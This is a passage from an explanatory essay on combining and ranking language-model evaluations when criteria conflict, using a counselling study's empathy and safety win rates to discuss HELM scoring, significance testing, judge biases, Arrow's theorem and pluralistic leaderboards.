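where $d_e$ and $d_s$ are its leads on empathy and safety and $w_e$ and $w_s$ are the weights that the judge gives them. Real judges may not add anything up, but any single verdict on answers with different strengths has to settle how much each strength counts.

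In the second phase of the counselling study, the judge preferred MODPO_Survey overall on almost every question, even though it rated the base model's answer safer on nearly half of the questions.

When a judge prefers a warmer answer to a safer one, it may have given safety very little weight, or it may have found the two answers nearly equal in safety and far apart in warmth. In the second case, even a large weight on safety would not have changed the result. A record of wins and losses fits both explanations, though they have very different implications for patients.

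Beikzadeh and colleagues gave clinicians 100 of these questions, selected to preserve the pattern in the judge's verdicts (about 100% for MODPO_Survey overall and 54% on safety). The clinicians seem to have weighed the criteria differently from the judge. Excluding ties, the judge agreed with the majority of clinicians on 70.3% of overall verdicts. The judge never chose the base model on these questions, so the only agreements were the 64 cases where both preferred MODPO_Survey. That implies about 91 questions without a tie, and most clinicians preferred the base model on about 27 of them. The clinicians' individual verdicts varied widely, so some of this disagreement is probably noise, but the judge's overall preference can't simply be substituted for theirs.

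The same issue affects models trained on overall preferences. The data may leave out something that influenced the judges, called hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning then ranks the alternatives by Borda count, which is how often each one wins on average across all the hidden contexts.

The criterion a judge had in mind can be one such context. Suppose that half of the judges in the counselling study had considered only empathy and half only safety, and that the researchers had recorded just their votes. The empathy-only model would have averaged 70.7% and the empathy-and-safety model 70.1%, as in the plain mean. If more of the judges had considered safety, the order would have been different. The share of judges who consider each criterion acts as its weight, even if nobody chose that share.

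### The case for win rates

Win rates can combine results from tests with different scales. A benchmark might measure one ability as a percentage of correct answers and another as a rating from 1 to 10, and the average of 80% and 7.5 has no useful meaning. Counting how many opponents a model beats on each test avoids this problem and limits the influence of a single extreme score. According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tests used different scales.

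HELM's version also gives every test the same spread. Without ties, the best model on a test always has a win rate of 100% and the worst has 0%. In the counselling study, the researchers counted wins question by question, which let the averages spread much further on empathy than on safety.

Applied to the counselling study, HELM's method treats empathy and safety as two tests and uses only the models' final places on each. The empathy-only model beats all six opponents on empathy and three on safety, for a mean win rate of 75%. The empathy-and-safety model beats five on each, for 83%. The plain mean puts the empathy-only model first, but the mean win rate does not.

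Gordienko and colleagues offer another argument for mean win rates, which is that they are difficult to manipulate. They imagine a developer who trains a model on the test questions themselves. The developer gets a perfect score on every task chosen for this, and the scores on other tasks stay the same. For every model on two leaderboards, the researchers then calculated how many tasks its developer would have to cheat on to reach first place. These are the medians:

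| Way of combining tasks | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Under pairwise majority, the winner has to do at least as well as each opponent on at least half of the tasks.

Mean win rates are less sensitive than mean scores to perfect results on some subjects, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model scores 60% on each of 57 subjects and the leader scores 80%. Each perfect score adds 40 points on one subject, so the model needs 29 of them to catch up on mean score. Now suppose there are 22 models, and on each subject this model beats half of its opponents while the leader beats 95%. A perfect score then closes the gap by at most about 55 points on that subject, because the model gains up to 50 and the leader loses about 5 by being overtaken. The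 model starts 45 points behind on every subject, so it needs about 47 perfect scores to catch up on mean win rate.

The advantage is less clear for models that are already close to the top, whose developers have the most to gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of models that could reach first place by cheating on five tasks or fewer was 0.49% under mean win rate, 0.33% under pairwise majority and 0.98% under mean score. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis makes cheating look easier than it is, because it assumes that a model gets perfect scores on the tasks it cheats on and loses nothing on the others.

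Their analysis covers tests with many tasks and right answers, so little of it applies to a comparison on two judged criteria. Still, something similar happened on a small scale in the counselling study, without any cheating. Training a model for one of the two criteria was enough to put it first on the plain mean, but not on HELM's mean win rate.

### Why HELM stopped using mean win rate

In March 2025, HELM introduced a new leaderboard that ranks models by mean score instead of mean win rate. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) explain in *HELM Capabilities* that they dropped mean win rate because it depends on the pool of opponents and because small changes in a score can swap two models' places.

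The counselling results show that a small change in scores can shift win rates a lot. Under HELM's old method, Joint-Loss DPO ties with the empathy-and-safety model at 83% because it comes first on safety and third on empathy. But it leads on safety by only 0.1 points. If that difference were reversed, the empathy-and-safety model would have 92% and Joint-Loss DPO only 75%, level with the empathy-only model. A plain mean of the scores would hardly change.

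The new leaderboard needed another way to handle different scales. Four of its five tests already produced scores from 0 to 1. The fifth, a conversation test called WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, so Xu, Mai and Liang rescaled its scores so that 1 became 0 and 10 became 1. Putting the tests on the same scale doesn't give them equal influence on the ranking. If every strong model scored between 7 and 8 on WildBench, their rescaled scores would differ by at most 0.11, and a test with a wider spread would largely determine their order.

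Unlike a win rate, a model's mean score doesn't depend on its opponents, but it still averages over criteria. Of the 22 models that Xu, Mai and Liang tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first overall with 0.679, yet other models were best on four of the five tests. Palmyra-X-004, from the company Writer, was best at following instructions but ninth overall, so anyone choosing a model for that ability would have needed the separate results. All five tests measure capabilities, and HELM reports safety on a separate leaderboard, so a high score in mathematics can't compensate for a poor one in safety.

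HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's project documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Other leaderboards still have to choose between a score that changes with the set of models being compared and one that depends on the tests' scales.

They can also publish more than one number. Shchur and colleagues kept average win rates for their forecasting benchmark but added a score that measures how much each model reduces errors compared with a fixed baseline. They also report the head-to-head win rate for every pair of models, with a confidence interval. If the top model's intervals are all above 50%, a reader can be fairly confident that it beats each rival and that its rank doesn't depend on large wins over weak models.

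Judged qualities such as empathy have no error to measure, but head-to-head win rates are available whenever a judge has compared every pair of models. Seven models form 21 pairs, so two criteria give 42 win rates, and Beikzadeh and colleagues print all of them in an appendix.

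## Telling a real reversal from measurement error

Two equally good models will rarely split 600 questions exactly 300 to 300, so a small lead on either criterion may be chance. A reversal is real only if model A beats model B on one criterion and loses to B on the other, both by more than chance would easily produce. Even a large win on empathy is not a reversal if the models nearly tie on safety.

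### How many wins are enough

Beikzadeh and colleagues checked every pair of models with McNemar's test. If A has the better answer on $b$ questions and B on $c$, leaving out ties, the test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

For equally good models, this exceeds 3.841 only about 5% of the time. With 600 questions and no ties, a split of 324 to 276 gives 3.840, which just misses. The winner needs 325 questions, or about 54%. The bar is higher when the judge decides fewer questions:

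| Questions without a tie | Wins needed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 34 | 64.2% |
| 100 | 60 | 60.0% |
| 142 | 83 | 58.5% |
| 600 | 325 | 54.2% |

In the counselling study, the empathy-only model beat all six opponents on empathy (p < 0.001), but MODPO_Empathy and Joint-Loss DPO both beat it on safety (p ≤ 0.01), so those two pairs meet the standard for a real reversal. The model's fourth place on safety is less certain, because the test found no clear difference between it and SFT_Empathy, which scored 3 points lower on average (p = 0.540).

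Two standard methods can give different answers when many comparisons are ties. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B not to capitulate, the trained model won 17 comparisons with the base model on persistence, lost 36 and tied 89. McNemar's test ignores the ties and gives p = 0.009. Counting each tie as half a win gives the trained model a win rate of 0.43, with a 95% interval that includes 0.50. The judge picked the base model about twice as often as the trained model when it picked a winner, but it declared a tie on most questions. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

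### What testing 21 pairs does to false positives

If seven models were all equally safe, testing all 21 pairs at the 5% level would produce about one falsely significant difference on average. The chance of at least one would be about 66% if the tests were independent, but they aren't quite independent because each model appears in six pairs.

Beikzadeh and colleagues mention no correction for running many tests. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 21 tests, p must be at most 0.0024, which takes at least 338 wins out of 600, or 56.3%. In the text, they report only that p was at most 0.01 for the safety results, which isn't enough to tell whether those results would pass. Readers can check using the head-to-head win rates in the appendix.

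Requiring a significant difference on both criteria gives some protection against false reversals. If two models are equal on both criteria, the chance of two false positives in opposite directions is about 0.1%, assuming that errors on the two criteria are unrelated. The risk is greater when one difference is real. If A is more empathetic than B and equally safe, a single false positive in B's favor on safety creates an apparent reversal, and the chance of that false positive is 2.5%.

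Twenty of the 21 model pairs in the counselling study differed significantly on empathy. If all seven models had been equally safe, the tests would have produced an average of 0.5 false reversals. Chance is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation for both reversals. Both reversed pairs include the empathy-only model, so one unlucky set of answers from it could have affected both.

### Why 50 personas are not 50 judges

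GPT-5 played all 50 simulated patients. If 50 independent judges each had a 60% chance of choosing the safer answer, their majority would choose it about 92% of the time. If all 50 made the same mistakes, the majority would choose it only 60% of the time, the same as one judge.

Real panels fall somewhere between these cases. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

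$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two judges' verdicts. With a correlation of 0.2, the 50 personas are equivalent to fewer than five independent judges, and with 0.5, to about two. The correlation may well be high for safety, because the sample patient profile contains little that would change GPT-5's safety verdict from one persona to the next.

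The researchers avoided the worst version of this mistake by running McNemar's test on the 600 majority verdicts, one per question. If they had treated all 30,000 individual verdicts on a pair as independent, a win rate of 50.6% would have counted as significant.

Their p-values therefore account for the random choice of questions, but not for the choice of judge. A small p-value means that GPT-5 would probably prefer the same model on another 600 posts of the same kind. If GPT-5 misjudges safety in some consistent way, adding questions would make the mistaken result more statistically significant.

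### Whether clinicians agree with the judge

To check GPT-5's verdicts, six licensed clinicians compared answers to 100 of the test questions. They saw the two answers side by side without the models' names and gave separate verdicts on safety, overall preference and the five qualities from the patient survey.

The paper measures agreement among the clinicians with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if all raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. The percentages in this table leave out ties:

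| | Safety | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa among the six clinicians | 0.184 | 0.048 |
| One clinician's agreement with the majority of the others | 80.0% | 65.5% |
| The judge's agreement with the clinician majority | 71.6% | 70.3% |

Both kappas are low, perhaps partly because a high kappa is hard to reach when one option is popular. Suppose clinicians chose MODPO_Survey 70% of the time, the base model 20% and a tie 10% (these shares are invented). Two clinicians choosing at random in those proportions would agree 54% of the time, and a kappa of 0.048 would mean they actually agreed about 56% of the time. Even so, trained professionals often disagreed about which of two answers was safer, so many questions may have no single correct order for a judge to recover.

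The paper concludes that the judge agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with each other. Its 70.3% agreement on overall preference is weak evidence of this, because the judge chose MODPO_Survey every time, and a rule of always doing so would get the same score. The safety result is more informative. The judge scored 71.6%, which is lower than a typical clinician, but with at most 100 questions the margin of error is about 9 points either way, which is wider than the gap. The comparison also favors the judge somewhat, because its verdict combines 50 simulated patients while each clinician answered alone.

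Agreement of 71.6% between the judge and the clinicians could be harmless or serious, depending on whether the judge's errors favor one model. If the errors are random, they pull every win rate towards 50%, so a model whose answers were safer on 70% of questions would appear to win about 59%. Such errors can hide a reversal but seldom create one. If all the errors favor the same model, a pair that should split 50 to 50 would come out at about 78 to 22. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the researchers would need to show which of the two models being compared the judge favored when it disagreed with the clinicians.

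The clinicians compared only MODPO_Survey and the base model, and the Prolific participants didn't judge the empathy-only model either, so neither group tested the reversal.

### Coders who disagreed about persistence

In the motivational interviewing experiment, three coders with two years of counselling training scored 96 answers for persistence and attunement, then compared 50 pairs. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.42 for attunement and 0.13 for persistence. This kappa compares two raters at a time and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. When Chen and colleagues used the scores to sort the answers into their four groups, Fleiss' kappa was 0.11.

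One coder caused much of the disagreement by giving pushy answers high scores for persistence. Chen and colleagues think this coder confused pushiness with persistence. The other two coders' agreement with each other on persistence was 0.65. The experiment's main finding was that training against confrontation lowers persistence, and this coder's scores show how easily people can disagree about what that finding means. If persistence includes pushiness, the training was meant to reduce it to some extent.

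When most coders preferred one answer in a pair, the automatic judge agreed with them 76% of the time on persistence and 71% on attunement, which is close to the counselling judge's rates. Chen and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-8B on labels from a different model family and changed the judge to match. Persistence was 0.41, compared with 0.40 originally, and attunement was 0.58, compared with 0.61. A quirk of one labeller or one judge is therefore unlikely to have caused the result.

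They also made the persistence scores more consistent. At first, two automatic judges often disagreed about whether an answer kept the subject of change alive, with a kappa of 0.33. Kappa rose to 0.60 after the researchers required judges to quote the words that kept the subject alive before giving a score of 2 or 3. The new rule is the most likely reason for the improvement. Although the two figures come from different sets of answers, agreement on attunement, whose instructions stayed the same, was lower on the second set.

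Judges can agree and still measure the wrong thing, so the researchers also scored real counsellors' replies from sessions that experts had already rated as high or low quality. Attunement averaged 1.56 in the high-quality sessions and 0.49 in the low-quality ones, while persistence was slightly lower in the high-quality sessions (1.66 against 1.95). This supports treating the two as separate qualities, since poor counsellors in these recordings tended to push the goal while failing to listen.

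### A judge that merges criteria hides reversals

A judge asked to rate safety may partly rate something else, such as how well each reply is written. If it does this for every criterion, all the rankings look alike and reversals disappear.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for this in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users. Four language models judged answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the two rankings had a correlation above 0.93, where 1 means the same order.

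The judges may have merged the criteria, or the better models may really have been better at everything. The questions may also have barely tested safety, since two answers to a harmless programming question are usually both safe. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion can lose its meaning when the questions don't suit it. Having the judges score one criterion at a time changed the scores a great deal but left the models in the same order, so scoring criteria separately doesn't guarantee that their rankings will differ.

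The judges' scores on the five criteria didn't fully explain their overall verdicts. The scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. An overall preference from such a judge therefore can't be read as a weighted sum of the criteria in its instructions.

GPT-5 didn't treat empathy and safety as the same quality in the counselling study, since it ranked the same model first on one and fourth on the other. But its safety judgments may have partly reflected empathy. If a warm tone made those judgments more favourable, the empathy-only model's true safety result would be worse than the measured 47.8%, and the reversal would be larger.

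### A judge that rewards the signs of safety can create them

The opposite error occurs when a judge reacts to phrases that often accompany safe answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as judges on 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related requests. In one test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that was identical except for an added opening, which apologized and said the chatbot could not respond. A good judge should have declared a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic copy safer.

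A more realistic test used answers from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's answers. That model's win rate rose by 10 to 15 points with five of the judges, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. With Command R as the judge, it fell by 8 points.

When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had answers rewritten at greater length with the same meaning, no judge's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points. Earlier studies had found that judges prefer longer answers, but longer answers often contain more information, which this test controlled for. Changing the order of the answers shifted one judge's win rates by up to 29 points. The counselling study balanced the order of its answers, which guards against this effect but not against the effect of apologies.

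The empathy-and-safety model beat the empathy-only model on safety by 14.8 points, a lead about as large as the biggest effect of an apology. Training for safety could have taught that model to apologize, add disclaimers or recommend a professional in every reply. Some of these additions would make patients safer, while others would only look safe. This comparison is limited because nobody has run the apology test on GPT-5 as a counselling judge, and no real pair of models differs by an apology in every answer. Beikzadeh and colleagues offer the models' answers on request, so another team could count such phrases, remove the empty ones and have the judge compare the answers again.

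A judge can have this problem even if it often agrees with people. If most safe answers in a data set contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will often agree with human annotators. The judges matched the majority of three trained annotators on only 62% to 71% of pairs overall, and every judge fell below 60% on self-harm, the category closest to counselling.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried panels of several models. The best panel combined three judges with different or opposite biases and was steadier than most single judges, although apologies and answer order still affected it. Fifty personas played by one model can't cancel out that model's biases in this way.

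### When test settings change the order

Parts of a test other than the judge can also change a ranking. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) kept the questions and models the same but varied the wording of the instructions, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the answers and the method of scoring. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5.

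For each pair of models, the researchers counted how many settings put each model ahead. The table shows the least stable pair on each benchmark and gives the share of settings that favored the model that won less often. This share can't exceed 50%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Settings favoring the less frequent winner | Orders of the three models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | common falsehoods | 47.9% | 5 of 6 |
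| BBQ | social bias in answers to questions | 43.8% | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | implicit hate speech | 35.4% | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | refusing harmless requests | 29.2% | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social stereotypes | 25.0% | 3 of 6 |

On TruthfulQA, one model led in 23 of the 48 settings and another led in nearly all the rest. On XSTest, a given model could come first, second or third depending on the settings.

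Some of these changes are less dramatic than they look. Li and colleagues count any lead, even a single question out of 295, so chance probably explains part of the instability. Some settings also measure different things, since one scoring method uses the answer a model writes and another compares the probabilities it gives to fixed options. Counting only written answers lowers the TruthfulQA figure from 47.9% to 36.1%. Leaving out the less standard settings removes the instability on CrowS-Pairs and reduces the number of different model rankings on XSTest to five.

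The study shows how a false reversal could arise, although it doesn't compare criteria. If one team measures empathy and another measures safety with different settings, the rankings may reverse because of the settings. In the counselling study, the judge assessed the same answers on both criteria, which rules out most of this problem. The judge still needed a different definition for each criterion, though, and the paper reports no results with other wordings. Repeating the comparison with a few reasonable definitions of safety would show how much the ranking depends on the definition.

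### Failures too rare to move an average

Even a perfectly accurate safety win rate can miss the most important failures. Suppose 1% of the questions, six out of 600, come from people in immediate danger. Giving the worse answer on all six would lower a model's win rate by at most one percentage point. The empathy-and-safety model, at 62.6%, would still have at least 61.6% and remain comfortably ahead of the empathy-only model.

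Crises can affect many people even if they are a tiny share of conversations. Beikzadeh and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 estimate that a million people a week discuss suicidal plans or intent with ChatGPT.

Six questions are also too few to estimate reliably how often a model fails in a crisis. If it handles all six well, its true failure rate could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 300 crisis questions without a failure to lower that limit to 1%.

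Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*, built a test consisting only of such cases. PsyCrisis contains 608 real posts in Chinese, of which 289 concern suicide, 115 self-injury without suicidal intent and 204 extreme hopelessness. Instead of comparing two answers, a judge checks each answer for five things:

- understanding and acceptance of the person's feelings
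- a practical, evidence-based way to manage distress
- open questions about what is wrong
- an explicit check for suicide, self-harm or violence
- encouragement to seek further help, with relevant resources

Each check is answered yes or no, so every model can fail, which is impossible in a head-to-head comparison. Six mental health professionals scored a sample of answers using the same checks and reached a kappa of 0.697. The counselling study's 0.184 isn't directly comparable, because those clinicians chose between two answers and could declare a tie. But clinicians can probably agree more easily on whether a reply asks about suicide than on which of two replies is safer.

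Cai and colleagues add the five checks into a total score, and one of those checks is empathy. A warm reply that never asks about suicide can therefore score 4 out of 5, the same as a cold reply that does everything else. Anyone looking for a reversal between empathy and safety would have to read the checks separately. The automatic judge's scores correlated only moderately with the experts' scores, at a little above 0.45.

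PsyCrisis still tests single replies, so, like the counselling study, it misses harm that builds up over a conversation.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations of up to ten turns with a simulated client. Another model rated each whole conversation for seven kinds of harm, including encouraging dependency, blaming the client and treating normal feelings as an illness. It also recorded whether the counselling model started the harm or went along with something the client began. The same sentence can be harmless in one conversation and damaging in another, so these ratings depend on the earlier turns.

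All eight models failed often, at overall rates from 91.4% to 99.7%. Encouraging dependency was among the most frequent failures. Rates so close to 100% are of little use for ranking the models. They are high partly because anything rated 2 or higher on a five-point severity scale counted as a failure. Lee and colleagues also designed the simulated client to provoke failures and revised its approach up to five times when a conversation went well. Ordinary clients would presumably encounter these failures less often.

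## Choosing one model when the rankings disagree

Suppose a counselling service wants to use one of the five models whose win rates Beikzadeh and colleagues published. It accepts these figures as accurate and cares only about empathy and safety.

Two models can be ruled out regardless of whether empathy or safety matters more. DPO_Soup scores 25.1 points lower than MODPO_Empathy on empathy and 4.2 points lower on safety, and SFT_Empathy scores lowest on both. The base model and GPT-4o would also be ruled out, because they rank below the empathy-only model on each criterion.

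That leaves three models:

| Model | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO_Empathy (empathy-only) | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO_Empathy (empathy-and-safety) | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Joint-Loss DPO | 70.8% | 62.7% |

### The weights at which the choice changes

The service could give empathy a weight $w$, give safety the rest, and choose the model with the highest weighted average. The empathy-only model then beats the empathy-and-safety model when

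$$16.0\,w > 14.8\,(1-w), \quad \text{or} \quad w > \frac{14.8}{30.8} \approx 0.48$$

Joint-Loss DPO trails the empathy-and-safety model by 6.8 points on empathy and leads it by 0.1 on safety. It ranks first only if $w$, the weight on empathy, is below 0.1/6.9, or about 1.5%. Hardly anyone would give empathy so little weight in a counselling model, and the 0.1-point lead may be due to chance, so the choice is between the other two models.

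The 48% cutoff is so close to an even split that small errors in the win rates could change which model equal weights favor. If the true gaps were 14.0 points on empathy and 16.8 on safety, the cutoff would be 55%. If they were 18.0 and 12.8, it would be 42%. Rescaling each criterion to run from 0 to 1 moves the cutoff to 79%, so the model that equal weights favor also depends on the choice of scale.

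The choice may be easier to think of as a trade. Compared with the empathy-only model, the empathy-and-safety model loses about 16 more of every 100 empathy comparisons and wins about 15 more of every 100 safety comparisons. A clinical director who would accept that trade should choose the empathy-and-safety model, whatever percentage she would have named for $w$.

Weighted averages also rule out some reasonable compromises. For example, another model might score 85% on empathy and 54% on safety (this ignores that adding it would shift the other averages). None of the three models beats it on both criteria, but no value of $w$ puts it first. It overtakes the empathy-and-safety model only when $w$ exceeds 54%, and at those weights the empathy-only model is ahead of both.

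### Floors and largest shortfalls

With a safety floor of 50%, the service rejects every model below 50% and picks the most empathetic of the rest. That is the empathy-and-safety model, and any floor above 47.8% and up to 62.6% gives the same answer. (The imaginary model with 85% and 54% would win under the 50% floor.)

The service could also measure how far each model falls short of the best score on each criterion, then choose the model whose largest shortfall is smallest:

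| Model | Empathy shortfall | Safety shortfall | Largest | Largest after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO_Empathy | 0 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 0.83 |
| MODPO_Empathy | 16.0 | 0.1 | 16.0 | 0.22 |
| Joint-Loss DPO | 22.8 | 0 | 22.8 | 0.31 |

On the published figures this favors the empathy-only model, by 1.1 points. After rescaling, it favors the empathy-and-safety model by a wide margin.

Each rule involves a value judgment about how to weigh empathy against safety. Under a weighted average, a large enough gain in empathy makes up for any loss of safety. Under a safety floor, no amount of empathy makes up for a score below the floor, but safety above the floor earns no credit, so Joint-Loss DPO's extra 0.1 points don't help it. Minimizing the largest shortfall treats a point lost on empathy as equal to a point lost on safety and ignores every loss except the largest.

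A minimum safety score seems the best fit for counselling, because a warm tone doesn't make up for a model missing someone's suicide risk. It would also make safety a hard constraint, as Beikzadeh and colleagues describe it.

### Why a floor needs a failure rate

Requiring an average safety win rate of at least 50% is a poor way to screen out unsafe models, because it only excludes models that are less safe than their average competitor. If all seven models missed nearly every suicide risk, some would still pass.

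The empathy-only model could also pass without any change to its answers. Its 47.8% is an average over six opponents. If the researchers added a weak seventh opponent that the model beat on 65% of the safety questions, its average would rise to (6 × 47.8 + 65)/7, or 50.3%.

A better floor would limit how often a model fails at something specific. The service might require that no more than 1% of replies to people in danger fail to ask about suicide. The yes-or-no checks in PsyCrisis, the Chinese crisis test, could measure this rate, which would not change if another model were added to the comparison.

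The counselling paper reports one absolute failure rate, for toxic language, which a classifier found in 7 of the base model's 600 answers and 3 of MODPO_Survey's. Three failures in 600 is 0.5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.3% at the 95% confidence level. With that many failures, 600 answers are too few to show that a model meets a strict floor, such as failing less than 1% of the time.

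Somebody still has to choose the limit, and clinicians may disagree about it. If no model meets a limit they can defend, the service should not use any of them on its own.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Choosing a rule would be easier if one way of combining rankings were clearly best. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can have all of these properties:

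- It always produces a complete ranking that doesn't contradict itself.
- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every criterion puts one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- No single criterion always determines the final ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how each criterion orders those two, so a third model can't change it.

The theorem applies whenever there are at least three models and two criteria. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) apply a version of it to benchmarks, treating models as the candidates and tests as the voters.

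The simplest method, majority comparison, ranks A above B if more criteria favor A, but it can give inconsistent results even for the three remaining counselling models. The empathy-only model ties with each of the other two, one criterion to one. If the 0.1-point safety gap between those two counts as a tie, the empathy-and-safety model beats Joint-Loss DPO because it scores higher on empathy. This is inconsistent, because two models that both tie with the empathy-only model should also tie with each other.

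Average win rates avoid contradictions of this kind but fail the last condition on the list. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests, in which a fourth model, D, joins A, B and C:

| Number of tests | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without D, A and B tie for first place with 10 wins each. Adding D brings B to 19 wins and A to 16 (the paper prints 17, but its own rankings give 16). The order of A and B stays the same on every test. B pulls ahead because it beats D on all nine tests, while A beats D on only six.

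One way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to use scores instead of rankings, since the theorem covers only methods that ignore the size of a lead. Zhang and Hardt accept that averaging scores avoids the theorem, but a test with a wide spread of scores can then dominate the result. Average win rates look like scores but don't avoid the theorem, because they count only which answer won each comparison, not by how much.

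Zhang and Hardt also measured how much irrelevant changes can alter the rankings on 18 real benchmarks. On benchmarks that average scores, they added random errors to the answer keys of some tests, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing which is really better. On benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the strongest models alone and then together with weaker ones. The more a benchmark's tests disagreed with one another, the more these changes could alter its overall ranking.

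A developer could get a perfectly stable ranking by copying one test many times, but the ranking would contain no more information than that single test. The three remaining counselling models rank in opposite orders on empathy and safety, so a combined ranking of them is likely to be unstable.

### When majority comparison works

Another reply is that Arrow's theorem assumes a method must handle every possible combination of rankings, while real criteria tend to follow patterns. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns under which majority comparison meets all of Arrow's other conditions.

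Without such a pattern, majorities can run in a circle. On the logic questions in MMLU, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Any of these three patterns rules out a circle:

- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models fit on a line, such as from smallest to largest, so that each criterion has one favorite point and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction.
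- **Group-separable rankings.** In any set of models, every criterion agrees that some group belongs entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Near agreement.** Any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of models.

Single-peaked and group-separable rankings guarantee a consistent result only when the number of criteria is odd and at least three. The guarantee for near agreement also requires at least three criteria, so none of these guarantees covers a choice based on empathy and safety alone.

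Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and criteria on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Majority comparison gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. But four of their six criteria were versions of accuracy. The ranking was always consistent when the criteria were three versions of accuracy, and consistent in 80.84% of cases when they were one version of accuracy plus speed and brevity, which is closer to the conflict between empathy and safety.

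A consistent ranking can still be a bad basis for a choice. The published empathy and safety rankings of the three remaining counselling models are exact opposites. If the service added a third criterion, empathy and safety would cancel out for every pair of models, and the majority ranking would match the ranking on the third criterion. If that criterion were brevity, the model with the shortest answers would win. The same would happen with any set of models on a two-criterion Pareto front, because the two criteria rank every pair on it in opposite orders.

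Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking for the three patterns first, then testing whether majority comparison still gives a consistent ranking. If it doesn't, one model may still beat all the others. If none does, they suggest shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group, then choosing among them based on the priorities of whoever will use the model.

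They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning problems. Only four datasets had one of the three patterns, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

### Leaderboards for people who want different things

The service discussed so far has one set of priorities, but a public leaderboard has many kinds of users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single ranking can leave a large minority's preferences unrepresented. In its example, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. A Bradley–Terry ranking matches the majority's order, so users who try only the top three models see a, b and c, which the 40% rank as the three worst.

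They then construct a second population that produces the same win rate for every pair of models, but in which every user's favorite is a, b or c, so the same top three now suits everyone. Win rates alone can't distinguish the two populations, so a leaderboard would need data on which votes came from the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. A top-$k$ list passes if, for each model outside it, at most $1/k$ of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the example with two opposed groups, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of the top three, so the list fails. Moving f into the top three would fix it.

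Their method builds rankings that come close to passing the test at every length. However, it needs each user to make many comparisons, roughly in proportion to $k$, and most leaderboard visitors vote only a few times. The proven guarantee for choosing a single list of $k$ models is also loose. It allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach about $16/k$, so with 16 models or fewer, everyone could be dissatisfied. In experiments based on LMArena votes, the method did considerably better than its guarantee, while the Bradley–Terry ranking could fail the test.

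There is good reason to use this kind of leaderboard when people differ in taste. One patient may want warmth and another plain advice, and both should find a suitable model near the top. There is less reason to use it for safety, because a model that misses a suicide risk is dangerous even to patients who like it. A counselling leaderboard could first exclude models that fail a minimum safety standard, then try to represent different preferences among the rest.

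Local stability doesn't help the service choose a single model. With $k = 1$ the limit is 100% of users, so any model passes.

### Alternatives to picking from the list

The service could send ordinary posts to the empathy-only model and posts that suggest danger to the empathy-and-safety model. It would then have to run both models and a classifier to choose between them. The classifier's mistakes would matter a great deal, because a post that it wrongly judged ordinary would go to the empathy-only model.

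If 100 of 10,000 posts came from people in danger, a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would send 10 people in danger to the less safe model and give 495 others a less empathetic answer. When posts are only two or three sentences long, even a good classifier would miss some people who don't mention the danger they are in.

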